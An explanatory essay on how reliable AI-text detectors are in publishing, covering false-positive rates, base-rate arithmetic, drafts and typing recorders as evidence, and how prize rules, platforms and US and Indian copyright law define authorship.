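A high score doesn't show who used the AI either. Pangram put the share of AI text in *Shy Girl* at about 78%, and that figure could be right even if, as Mia Ballard says, it was an editor who used AI on the book.

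Some human writing also resembles AI text on purpose. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz wrote imitation chatbot conversations and marketing copy for her novel *Delete Your Account*, due in 2027. She worries about what will happen if a detector flags them, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report. A reader of the whole book would understand why those pages sound like a chatbot, but someone who posts a screenshot of the detector's score may not explain that context.

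### The Authors Guild's test of five detectors

In May 2026 the Authors Guild tested five detectors on ten articles from its own website, all published in 2022 or earlier. The articles included an obituary of Joan Didion and several reports on court cases. LLMs were not yet widely available then, so an accurate detector should have scored every article at or near zero.

| Detector | Lowest AI score | Highest AI score | Articles scored above 50% |
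|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 0 of 10 |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

A high score from Sidekicker is worthless as evidence of AI writing, because human-written articles get high scores too. ZeroGPT is not much better: it rated the Didion obituary 66% AI, and it gave a score of 30.58% to an essay that an Inside Higher Ed columnist had published eight days before ChatGPT came out. Reports that "an AI detector" flagged a text should therefore name the detector. The Week's *When bots write books* recounts that Bartz was furious when a detector rated her own writing 82% AI, but that figure means little unless we know which detector produced it.

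The Guild's test used only human-written text. A program that rated every text 0% AI would have matched Pangram's perfect result, so the test can't show whether Pangram catches AI text.

Ten articles are also too few to establish that false positives are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 26% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of passing ten in a row (0.74¹⁰). By the usual 95% standard, ten clean results therefore rule out only false positive rates above about 26%. This assumes that the ten trials are independent, but the articles came from one organisation and probably share a house style. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 by the same standard, the Guild would have needed about 30,000 human texts without an error.

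The test gave stronger evidence that some detectors are bad than that others are good. Its results also don't fit well with the Guild's explanation of why detectors fail. The Guild warns that detectors can't tell a skilled writer's clear, economical prose from a machine's imitation of it, but three of the five detectors made few errors on the test's articles, which were edited, professional prose.

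### What larger studies found

The most useful checks of Pangram's false positive rate come from the studies of undisclosed AI use, which also tested it on text from before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 older opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues checked, and about 1 in 450 older abstracts at the AACR's cancer journals.

Pangram advertises lower error rates. The Week gives the company's claim as 1 in 10,000, the figure Pangram also uses for creative writing, while The Week's *Pangram* (2026) gives 1 in 24,000. At 1 in 10,000, the newspaper check should have produced at most one error, and most likely none. The studies may have found higher rates because they used earlier versions and because scientific abstracts are short. But a publisher weighing a contract should probably rely on the higher figures until someone outside the company confirms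 the lower ones.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas measured how often Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source detector flagged human writing as AI or missed AI text. They used texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram's rates for both errors were near zero, and they stayed low for passages of under 50 words and for AI text altered by a "humanizer", a tool that paraphrases text to avoid detection. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The company advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000, a fiftieth of that limit, so the study is better evidence that Pangram beats its rivals than that it achieves the advertised rate.

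Results like these also become outdated quickly. The company has to retrain its classifier as new LLMs appear, and makers of humanizers can test their products against the latest version. Friedman, who thinks highly of Pangram, wonders whether it will keep up with writers who use AI in more sophisticated ways.

Many common objections to detectors date from 2023. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI was most definitely used in writing this article* (2023) reports that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to universities, first claimed an error rate of 1% and later 4%. OpenAI shut down its own detector that year. The same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors at the time often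 relied on how predictable the words were, and people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words.

This finding doesn't apply to classifiers trained on labelled examples, though a newer detector could have its own bias. The AACR study gives some reassurance, even though Pangram flagged authors outside English-speaking countries more often than others. If half of the abstracts from before ChatGPT came from those countries and all the errors fell on them, the false positive rate for those authors would still be only 0.44%, far too low to explain the gap. But scientists who publish in English are not typical of all second-language writers, so a fiction prize with international entrants would need its own check.

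Edited text is harder to classify. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai, Emi and colleagues, most of them at Pangram, trained a model to estimate how heavily an LLM had edited a human text. They had an LLM edit human writing, measured how much each result differed from the original, and used those measurements as training labels. On a standard measure, the model scored 94.7% when sorting texts into two groups and 90.4% when separating human, AI and mixed writing. Rules that allow light polishing but ban drafting depend on this three-way distinction.

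Other detectors may miss text that AI has only lightly edited, which could be why Originality.ai passed most of the medical articles that disclosed AI writing help. This does little harm if the AI fixed a few sentences, but it means a clean scan doesn't verify an author's statement that they used no AI.

Scores close to a detector's threshold can also change abruptly. The Week reports that Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant in Mexico, ran a science fiction manuscript that agents kept rejecting through Originality.ai. The result was 100% confidence that he had used AI, but after he deleted a few sentences it changed to 100% human. The score probably doesn't measure how much of the text was AI-generated, since so small a cut could hardly have removed all of it. An editor who saw only the first result couldn't have known that a minor edit would reverse it.

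### How many flags are false?

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-generated. An editor with a flagged manuscript needs to know the share of flagged texts that are human-written, which also depends on what share of all manuscripts are AI-generated.

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, and LLMs wrote 100 of them. Its detector correctly flags 90% of the AI manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. That is 90 AI manuscripts and 9 human ones, so 9 of the 99 flags are false.

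If only 10 of the 1,000 manuscripts are AI-generated, the same detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 human ones. An editor who rejected all of the roughly 19 flagged manuscripts would therefore reject slightly more human manuscripts than AI-generated ones.

A lower false positive rate changes the result a lot. The middle row below uses roughly the rate that Russell and colleagues found for old opinion pieces, and the last row uses the rate Pangram claims.

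| Human texts wrongly flagged | False flags if 100 of 1,000 manuscripts are AI-generated | False flags if 10 of 1,000 are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 of 99 | About 10 of 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 90 |

If Pangram's claim of a 1 in 10,000 false positive rate is right, a flag is strong evidence even where AI manuscripts are rare. But false flags add up when many people run scans, and tools like Substack's let any reader run one. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of every million human texts. If the Commonwealth Foundation had scanned all 7,806 entries for its 2026 prize, it should have expected at most one false flag at 1 in 10,000, but up to eight at 1 in 1,000.

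Pangram scores a long book in segments, which gives it more chances to make an error. An 80,000-word novel contains about 320 segments of 250 words. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 human-written segment in 10,000 at random, a human-written novel would have about a 3% chance of containing at least one flagged segment. One flagged segment is therefore little cause for concern, but random errors would almost never produce a hundred in one novel.

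A detector's false positives may not be random. If it misclassifies a writer's style, it could wrongly flag passages throughout her book and again in her next one. Running the same scan twice won't reveal this, but scanning something she published before ChatGPT might. If the detector flags that too, it is probably reacting to her style. If her old work scores zero and the new manuscript scores 90%, a false positive is less likely, though her style may have changed. A first novelist may have no published work to compare, but she probably has old essays or long emails. The check takes little effort, and an editor could run it before telling anyone else about the first result.

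### What drafts can prove

An accused writer usually offers notes, earlier versions and dated files as evidence of how they wrote the text. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens had eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country*, but her agent still withdrew it after a publisher's scan. Friedman writes that the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK, and argues that such drafts may prove nothing about AI use.

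She argues that a writer can have genuine notebooks and early drafts even if the finished text contains a great deal of AI wording. For example, a writer who has worked on a book for years and got stuck might give Claude their notes and chapters, then ask it to repair a plot hole in Chapter 4, suggest a better ending and fix the pacing. The writer's own material would help the LLM write a better book. People who doubt this tend to imagine someone typing a prompt and receiving a novel, which would leave no drafts.

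Friedman therefore sees no point in writers creating a record they wouldn't otherwise have. She adds that a record can count against its author, as may have happened to Thélyson Orélien, whose publisher dropped him after finding traces of AI in early versions of his novel.

She is right that a pile of drafts doesn't prove a person wrote the final text, but drafts can be much more informative about a particular passage. Suppose Pangram flags 18 paragraphs of Chapter 1. If they appear word for word in a 2019 draft, an LLM almost certainly didn't write them, and the detector is wrong. If they first appear in the ninth draft, complete and unlike anything in the eighth, the editor can ask the writer how she produced them. The writer may have a good answer, such as that she wrote them by hand on a train, and she may still have the notebook.

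Dated drafts can help show who wrote a text only if the dates are reliable. Anyone can change the date on a file on their own computer, and an LLM can produce a rough "early draft" of a finished chapter in seconds. A version history on an online service, or an old email with the chapter attached, is harder to fake. Jerry Falade has offered evidence of this kind for his novel, including dated WhatsApp messages. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), he listed this evidence only after his agents had withdrawn the book. A 2024 message about a character would be good evidence that the character existed then, but weaker evidence about who worded the chapter.

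Records of what a writer asked an LLM would often reveal more than drafts. An agent can request them but can't know whether the writer has another account. A court might be able to order both sides to hand over these records, and Friedman warns that an author who sues must be ready for a "very bruising" exchange of evidence. The prospect of that exchange, along with the cost, may be why nobody seems to have tested a detector's result in court.

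### Typing recorders

Several companies now sell software that creates process evidence as the writer works. 凤凰网 lists Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Between them, these programs record typing and revisions, or register a text with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so a writer who registers a chapter's hash can later prove that the chapter existed in exactly that form on that date.

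Registering a text doesn't prove who wrote it. ObraVera's developer concedes that the service can show who registered a text and when, but not whether an LLM generated it. A hash would have been excellent evidence in 2019, but it is much weaker for a chapter written in 2026, because the author could have generated the text a minute before registering it.

A recording of typing is better evidence, because it can show false starts, deletions and how long each paragraph took. Max Spero, whose company sells a competing product, an AI detector, points out that someone can retype AI text word by word or use a program that imitates typing. At 40 words a minute, retyping an 80,000-word novel would take about 33 hours. Hardly anyone would go to that much trouble for a newsletter post, but plenty of people would for a seven-figure advance, so recordings are less convincing when more is at stake.

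Programs that record typing also suit some writers better than others. Many writers move between several documents or dictate notes on a phone, and a single program will miss part of that work. Jamir Nazir, who says he dictates because he can't sit and type for long, would have had little typing to record. A recorder also has to be running from the start, so it can't help a writer who first hears of it when someone accuses her.

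Friedman doubts that publishers and agents will adopt a system that takes time or money. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild thinks it unreasonable to make writers produce extra evidence that they are human, and the Guild opposes making such tools compulsory. If publishers came to expect recordings, a writer without one would look suspicious even if she had never used AI, and writers least able to afford the software would be among the first harmed.

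### Can an accused writer defend herself?

An innocent writer has no defence if a detector's score is enough to condemn a manuscript and no draft can clear it. Many writers reacted angrily to Mertens's case for this reason. SmarterArticles writes of Falade's novel, "The manuscript did not fail a test. It failed to be provable." There was no standard of proof and nobody to hear an appeal.

Agents and editors have a similar problem. In an article about prizes, Friedman notes that writers can say "you can't prove otherwise" whether or not they used AI, and that organisations that ban AI but cannot detect it may end up rewarding its use. Coach House Books in Toronto accepts that risk. Its editorial director, Alana Wilcox, considers existing detection tools unreliable and asks writers to be upfront about AI-generated material, according to *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren’t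 AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026).

How much proof an editor needs should depend on what she plans to do. She can reject a submission because she dislikes the first page, so a high Pangram score is reason enough to hesitate, and she needn't accuse anyone. Such caution can still harm writers. Bricio fears that agents and publishers will avoid unknown writers altogether, according to The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy* (2026). An editor should have better evidence than a score before ending a contract, which takes away something the writer already has, or making a public accusation, which may follow the writer to every other publisher.

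Several kinds of evidence can be convincing together even if none is convincing alone, provided they don't all come from the same source. Friedman points out that readers had analysed the prose of *Shy Girl* before The New York Times or Hachette acted. But if a reader looks for signs of AI only after seeing a detector score of 100%, her impression adds little evidence. An editor could avoid this by giving the manuscript, along with a few others that nobody suspects, to a colleague who doesn't know the score.

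Suspicion also harms writers without any formal decision. 凤凰网 reports that Bartz has heard of authors who received many bad reviews on Goodreads because their books "read like AI". The journalist Alex Kirshner writes in Slate, as quoted by The Week, that he runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. Someone who publishes AI text can use the same scan to see which paragraphs to disguise.

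### The Authors Guild's advice to publishers

The Guild wants publishers to be extremely cautious about detectors and never to rely on them alone. It says publishers should at least disclose their methodology, keep up with how accurate their tools are, and give authors "a fair and full opportunity to defend themselves".

To use that opportunity, an author would need to know which detector and version the publisher used and which passages it flagged. A bare percentage gives her nothing to answer. With the passages, she can look for them in her drafts, or find that they are the ones her copy editor rewrote. She would also need time, and preferably a decision by someone other than the person who first suspected her. An academic whose paper a journal wrongly flagged had none of this. He sent the editor evidence in his defence, and the editor replied only with thanks for his interest and hopes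 of future contributions, according to Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*

The Guild says publishers should never cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of accusations or detector results alone, and that doing so would be a material breach of contract. The claim of breach holds if the publisher's only ground is the author's warranty, because a detector score doesn't establish that she broke it. But a contract may also let the publisher reject a manuscript it finds unsatisfactory, and then the publisher might not have to mention AI. Authors who want the Guild's standard could ask for it in the contract.

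By October 2026 the Authors Guild had also issued separate guidance for publishers on detectors and undisclosed AI use, in which it asks authors to be transparent as well. That is a reasonable exchange, since a publisher can investigate a flagged passage much more easily if the author has already said where she used AI. The Guild offers legal help to members who have been falsely accused. However, it addresses its warning about breach of contract to publishers, whereas Falade's and Mertens's own agents withdrew their novels.

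## Where does assistance end and authorship begin?

Under the EU's labelling rule, a climate scientist can publish a book written entirely by an LLM without a label if she checks it carefully and takes responsibility for it. The Authors Guild would not let her put its Human Authored mark on that book, because the LLM chose the words. Other rules depend on who had the ideas or on whether the text misled its readers, and many rules combine several of these tests.

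### Who chose the words?

Writing a page involves hundreds of small decisions, and making them can change what a writer thinks. A reporter who hesitates between "refused" and "declined" has to work out what the minister did. If an LLM supplies the verb, she may never consider the question. This is the best argument for a test based on wording, and it applies to a routine report as much as to a poem. The test is also practical because an editor can see the words but not the thinking behind them.

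Publishers accept a politician's memoir in which a ghostwriter worded every sentence, and a novel half rewritten by an editor, even though the named author didn't choose those words. The Authors Guild's mark requires only that "one or more human beings" wrote the text, so the memoir seems to qualify, even if buyers wrongly believe that the politician wrote it. A test that accepts a ghostwriter's words but rejects an LLM's doesn't measure how much the named author did. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as ghostwriters' need for income.

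### Who had the ideas?

Scholars get credit mainly for their findings and arguments, so people don't think less of a theorem because a colleague corrected the mathematician's English. For the same reason, the *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) compares the author's intellectual contribution with the AI's. Akira Kato, who criticises that policy on EJIL: Talk!, points out that new technology has repeatedly changed which skills scholars need. If LLMs make it easy to phrase an argument, choosing a good question matters more, and scholars would still get credit for that under a test based on ideas.

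The same test works badly for fiction. Shakespeare took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from a poem by Arthur Brooke, and few people would call Brooke the play's author. Someone who types "a murder on a submarine, and the cook did it" and receives a novel has supplied the central idea but has hardly written the book. Ideas are also hard to trace. A novelist who has discussed her plot with Claude for a month may not remember which of them suggested the ending.

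### Who takes responsibility?

An author who has to answer for a text has a reason to check it, and readers know whom to hold to account. Nobody needs to work out how she wrote it, because a false quotation is her fault whether she or an LLM typed it. The test will still work if LLM prose becomes impossible to recognise.

Authors should take responsibility for their work, but taking responsibility for a text doesn't make someone its author. Suppose an LLM writes a newspaper's report of a council meeting, and an editor checks every sentence against the minutes before approving it. The newspaper is responsible for the report, and its readers get accurate news, but the editor didn't write it, just as she doesn't write the agency stories she approves every day. Similarly, a student who vouches for every sentence of an LLM's essay still hasn't done the assignment.

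Fiction has few facts to check, so it also isn't obvious what taking responsibility for a novel would involve, beyond accepting criticism of it.

### Did the text mislead its readers?

Ghostwriting is easier to defend on this test. Many readers assume that a politician had help with his memoir, but they expect a personal essay to be in the essayist's own words. Substack relies on this test when it objects to hidden AI use but not to AI itself. A rule based on what readers expect can treat a press release and a poem differently without first defining authorship.

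However, readers of the same newsletter may expect different things, and their expectations will change. If most people come to assume that LLMs write newsletters, a writer who generates all of hers will mislead hardly anyone, even if she discloses nothing. The test also doesn't identify an author. Someone who sends *Clarkesworld* a story and says that an LLM generated it deceives nobody, but he still isn't the story's author.

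The editorial board of a newsletter called The Hinternet proposed a scale of reliance on AI from 0 to 10, which Substack included in a collection of proposals. A single scale is difficult to apply because which of two uses deserves the higher number can depend on which of the four tests is applied. For example, an LLM that translates a writer's own story replaces all her words but keeps her ideas. If she instead writes up a detailed plot that an LLM invented, many of the ideas come from the LLM even though she chose the words.

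### What American copyright protects

Copyright law defines authorship for a narrower purpose, to decide who can stop others from copying a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not make a person the author of an AI system's output.

The Office relies partly on older cases about commissioned work. In one, a non-profit organisation gave a sculptor a concept and detailed suggestions, but an appeals court held that these were only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. In another, a man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps was the author, because the printer followed his instructions without changing the substance. The Office thinks today's AI systems do much more than the printer did. Its earlier *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) uses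 the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. The user picks the subject and style, but the LLM determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

In a small demonstration, the Office also gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a picture of a cat in spectacles, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. Gemini left out the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. A better model might include the wood, but it would still have to determine everything the prompt didn't mention, such as the cat's breed.

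The U.S. Copyright Office holds that revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't make the user the author of the output, because each attempt produces another unpredictable result and copyright doesn't reward effort. An association of Christian publishers disagreed, comparing the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches her vision. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared the user instead to someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery, which doesn't make that person its painter.

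Gervais's comparison works well against someone who picks the best of 20 outputs. It is weaker against someone who writes a prompt several pages long, and three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should be enough. Writing complicates the question further because, unlike with a picture of a cat, the prompt and the output are both prose. If a novelist's prompt contains sentences that she wants in the finished chapter, she has already written part of it.

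Under the US Copyright Office's approach, an author who feeds her own work into an AI system keeps the copyright in any part of it that is still recognisable in the output. For example, the artist Kris Kashtanova used a drawing of a masked face and roses to generate a realistic image, and the Office registered only the human drawing that remained visible in it. A writer who has an LLM turn her first-person story into the third person would presumably be in a similar position.

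A person can also own a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, and creative changes to it. Suppose an LLM drafts an 80,000-word novel and a writer rewrites a quarter of it. She can claim her 20,000 words and perhaps the arrangement of the whole, but in principle someone else could reprint a chapter she left untouched.

The same rules explain why a client can own the rights to a ghostwritten book but not to a generated one. A human ghostwriter is an author and can transfer the rights to the client by contract, but an LLM has no rights to transfer and can't sign a contract.

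### Disclaiming AI text

American authors need to register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can enforce the copyright in court. An applicant whose book contains AI-generated text must describe what a human contributed. If the AI text is more than de minimis, she must also exclude it from her claim in the "Material Excluded" field. A brief description is enough, and an applicant who is unsure can state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the Office to contact her. Applicants should not list the AI as an author.

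If an author doesn't disclose AI-generated text in her application, the Copyright Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard the registration in an infringement lawsuit if she knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. An author who has already registered a book without disclosing its AI-generated text can correct the record with a supplementary registration.

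Disclosing AI use to the US Copyright Office harms an author less than disclosing it to a prize jury would. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and an author who excludes an AI-generated chapter from her copyright claim keeps her rights in the rest.

### American courts and an Indian registrar

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image he said his AI system had created autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). Thaler had said he played no part in generating the image, so his case doesn't settle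 how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

Jason Allen's case might clarify whether writing detailed prompts can make someone an author. He used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and is asking a federal court to overturn the US Copyright Office's refusal to register it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarises the arguments. Allen says the Office applies a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture. The government replies that his prompts were ideas, and that he could have registered his own Photoshop work if he had agreed to disclaim the rest. The case was still undecided in early July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even if Allen wins, novelists won't know exactly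 how detailed their prompts need to be, because his case is about a picture.

India's Registrar of Copyrights also considered Thaler's image and, in an order of 31 August 2026, refused to record his system, DABUS, as the author because it is neither a natural nor a juristic person. But Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* explains that the Registrar considered Thaler to be the person who caused the work to be created, which matters because Indian law has a specific provision on who is the author of a computer-generated work. The office also accepted that the image was original enough, according to Setindiabiz's *AI and Copyright in India*. The application failed because Thaler kept DABUS listed as the author.

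An image that nobody can own in the United States might therefore have had an owner in India if Thaler had put his own name on the form. Causing a work to exist is a much looser standard than choosing its words, and is probably closest to taking responsibility for the work. But this standard may not help most people who use chatbots. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, writes that the ruling offers a route to copyright for a person who controls the inputs and the creative process, but less certainty for someone who only prompts, selects or edits.

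### One writer under six rules

Suppose a writer whose first language is Portuguese uses AI in one of six ways. The table shows whether she could then certify a book as Human Authored, compete for a Nebula, earn money from a story on Medium, sell a book through Amazon's KDP, add an article to English Wikipedia or publish a paper in EJIL. "Polishing" means an LLM rephrases many of her sentences. A question mark after an answer means the rule's wording supports it but leaves some doubt.

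| Use of AI | Human Authored | Nebula | Medium (paid) | KDP | English Wikipedia | EJIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-level outline | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Polishing sentences | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Translating her own draft | No? | No | Unclear | Yes, if reported | No? | Yes? |
| Drafting one paragraph | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, if reported | No | Unclear |
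| Drafting the full text, which she revises | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if reported | No | No? |

KDP is the only one that accepts all six uses. An author must tell KDP if an LLM drafted even one paragraph of her novel, but she doesn't have to report using an LLM to polish the whole book.

Only the Nebula and KDP rules clearly settle the translation of her own draft. English Wikipedia allows LLM translation of articles from other language editions of Wikipedia, so she might be able to publish the draft on Portuguese Wikipedia first and then translate it, if she did all the required checks. The Authors Guild treats a translation as a separate work that needs its own certificate, and an LLM's translation would presumably not qualify, because almost none of its wording is human. But the Guild lets authors use its Human Authored logo in connection with a translation if they make clear that it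 refers to the underlying book. She could therefore apparently put the logo on her AI-translated novel, with a note that it covers only the Portuguese original.

The drafted paragraph is hard to judge because "de minimis" has no numerical threshold. A paragraph of 150 words is about 0.2% of an 80,000-word novel but 5% of a 3,000-word story. At EJIL, length would probably matter less than content, since a paragraph containing the main argument might earn a human contributor co-authorship, while a summary of the facts would not. How Medium would treat the full draft depends on how much she revises it.

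The American copyright rules treat the same six uses differently again. If she used AI for spelling or an outline, she would have nothing to disclaim. If she used it for polishing or translation, she would keep her rights in whatever remains recognisably hers, but would probably have to exclude the LLM's wording from her claim. If the LLM drafted the full text, she could claim little more than her revisions and arrangement. Copyright can protect some passages of a book and leave others free to copy, but a prize jury has to accept or reject the whole story, which is one reason prize rules cause more bitterness.

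### Is it fair to writers who need help with wording?

One of the first "How I make this" statements that Substack published is from a writer whose first language isn't English and who uses AI as a native speaker might use a copy editor. The writer says, "It shapes the prose, never the substance." If that is accurate, the writer had the ideas, can answer for them and has told readers about the help, so only a test of authorship based on wording would count against the result.

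Some disabled writers make a similar case. Several people told the Copyright Office that protecting AI-generated work would allow more people with physical and cognitive disabilities to create, and a law clinic in Brooklyn mentioned tools that improve the writing of people with cognitive disabilities. The Office replied that copyright is already available when such a tool recasts or adapts what the author has expressed, and that the same rule applies to everyone.

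The US Copyright Office gives the example of the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded a song, and an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings converted it into Travis's voice while preserving Dupré's phrasing. The Office registered the recording. The example is of limited help to disabled writers who use an LLM to turn notes into sentences, because the LLM then supplies the phrasing, which in the recording came from a person.

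A rule that lets a human editor rewrite any sentence but forbids an LLM to do the same favours writers who can pay for an editor. At two cents a word, a hypothetical but modest price, editing an 80,000-word novel would cost $1,600. The rule also favours writers who publish in their native language.

Other writers believe that the work of writing is choosing the words. The novelist Lincoln Michel argues that AI output can't be art because it isn't the product of choices. Archie Hall, a columnist at *The Economist* who is very optimistic about what AI will do for the economy, wrote that people should shun AI prose "even if it is perfectly bearable to read". On this view, a writer who hands over the wording has given up the part that made her a writer, even if she needed the help.

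Michel's argument is strongest when a writer accepts a whole rewritten page. It is weaker when she considers each suggestion and rejects many of them, because she is then making choices, though fewer than if she had written every sentence herself. People can often recognise the right phrase in a second language even when they couldn't have produced it, so someone who reads English much better than she writes it may still use real judgement in choosing among an LLM's suggestions.

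The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of writing. The journalist Teddy Brown, whom Substack has quoted, thinks most commercial writing was never creative expression, and worries more that nobody will be able to make a living from it. A consultant who explains tax law in her third language loses little if an LLM chooses the adjectives, and her readers gain some clarity. In a short story entered for a prize, the adjectives may be much of what the judges assess. A fiction prize can therefore reasonably refuse AI wording, while a newsletter platform has much less reason to do so. The prize could be fairer to writers in other languages by accepting their originals and paying human translators.

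An exemption for writers who need AI would be hard to apply. Substack also published a statement from a clinician with 30 years of practice and six books, who uses AI trained on her own writing to edit and publish more efficiently. She can evidently write a book, but she describes much the same help as the non-native speaker does. To tell need from convenience, an editor would have to ask about people's health or education, and some writers would rather lose a commission than answer. Voluntary disclosure raises a milder form of the same problem, since the writer who disclosed learning English as a second language now tells this to everyone who scans a post.
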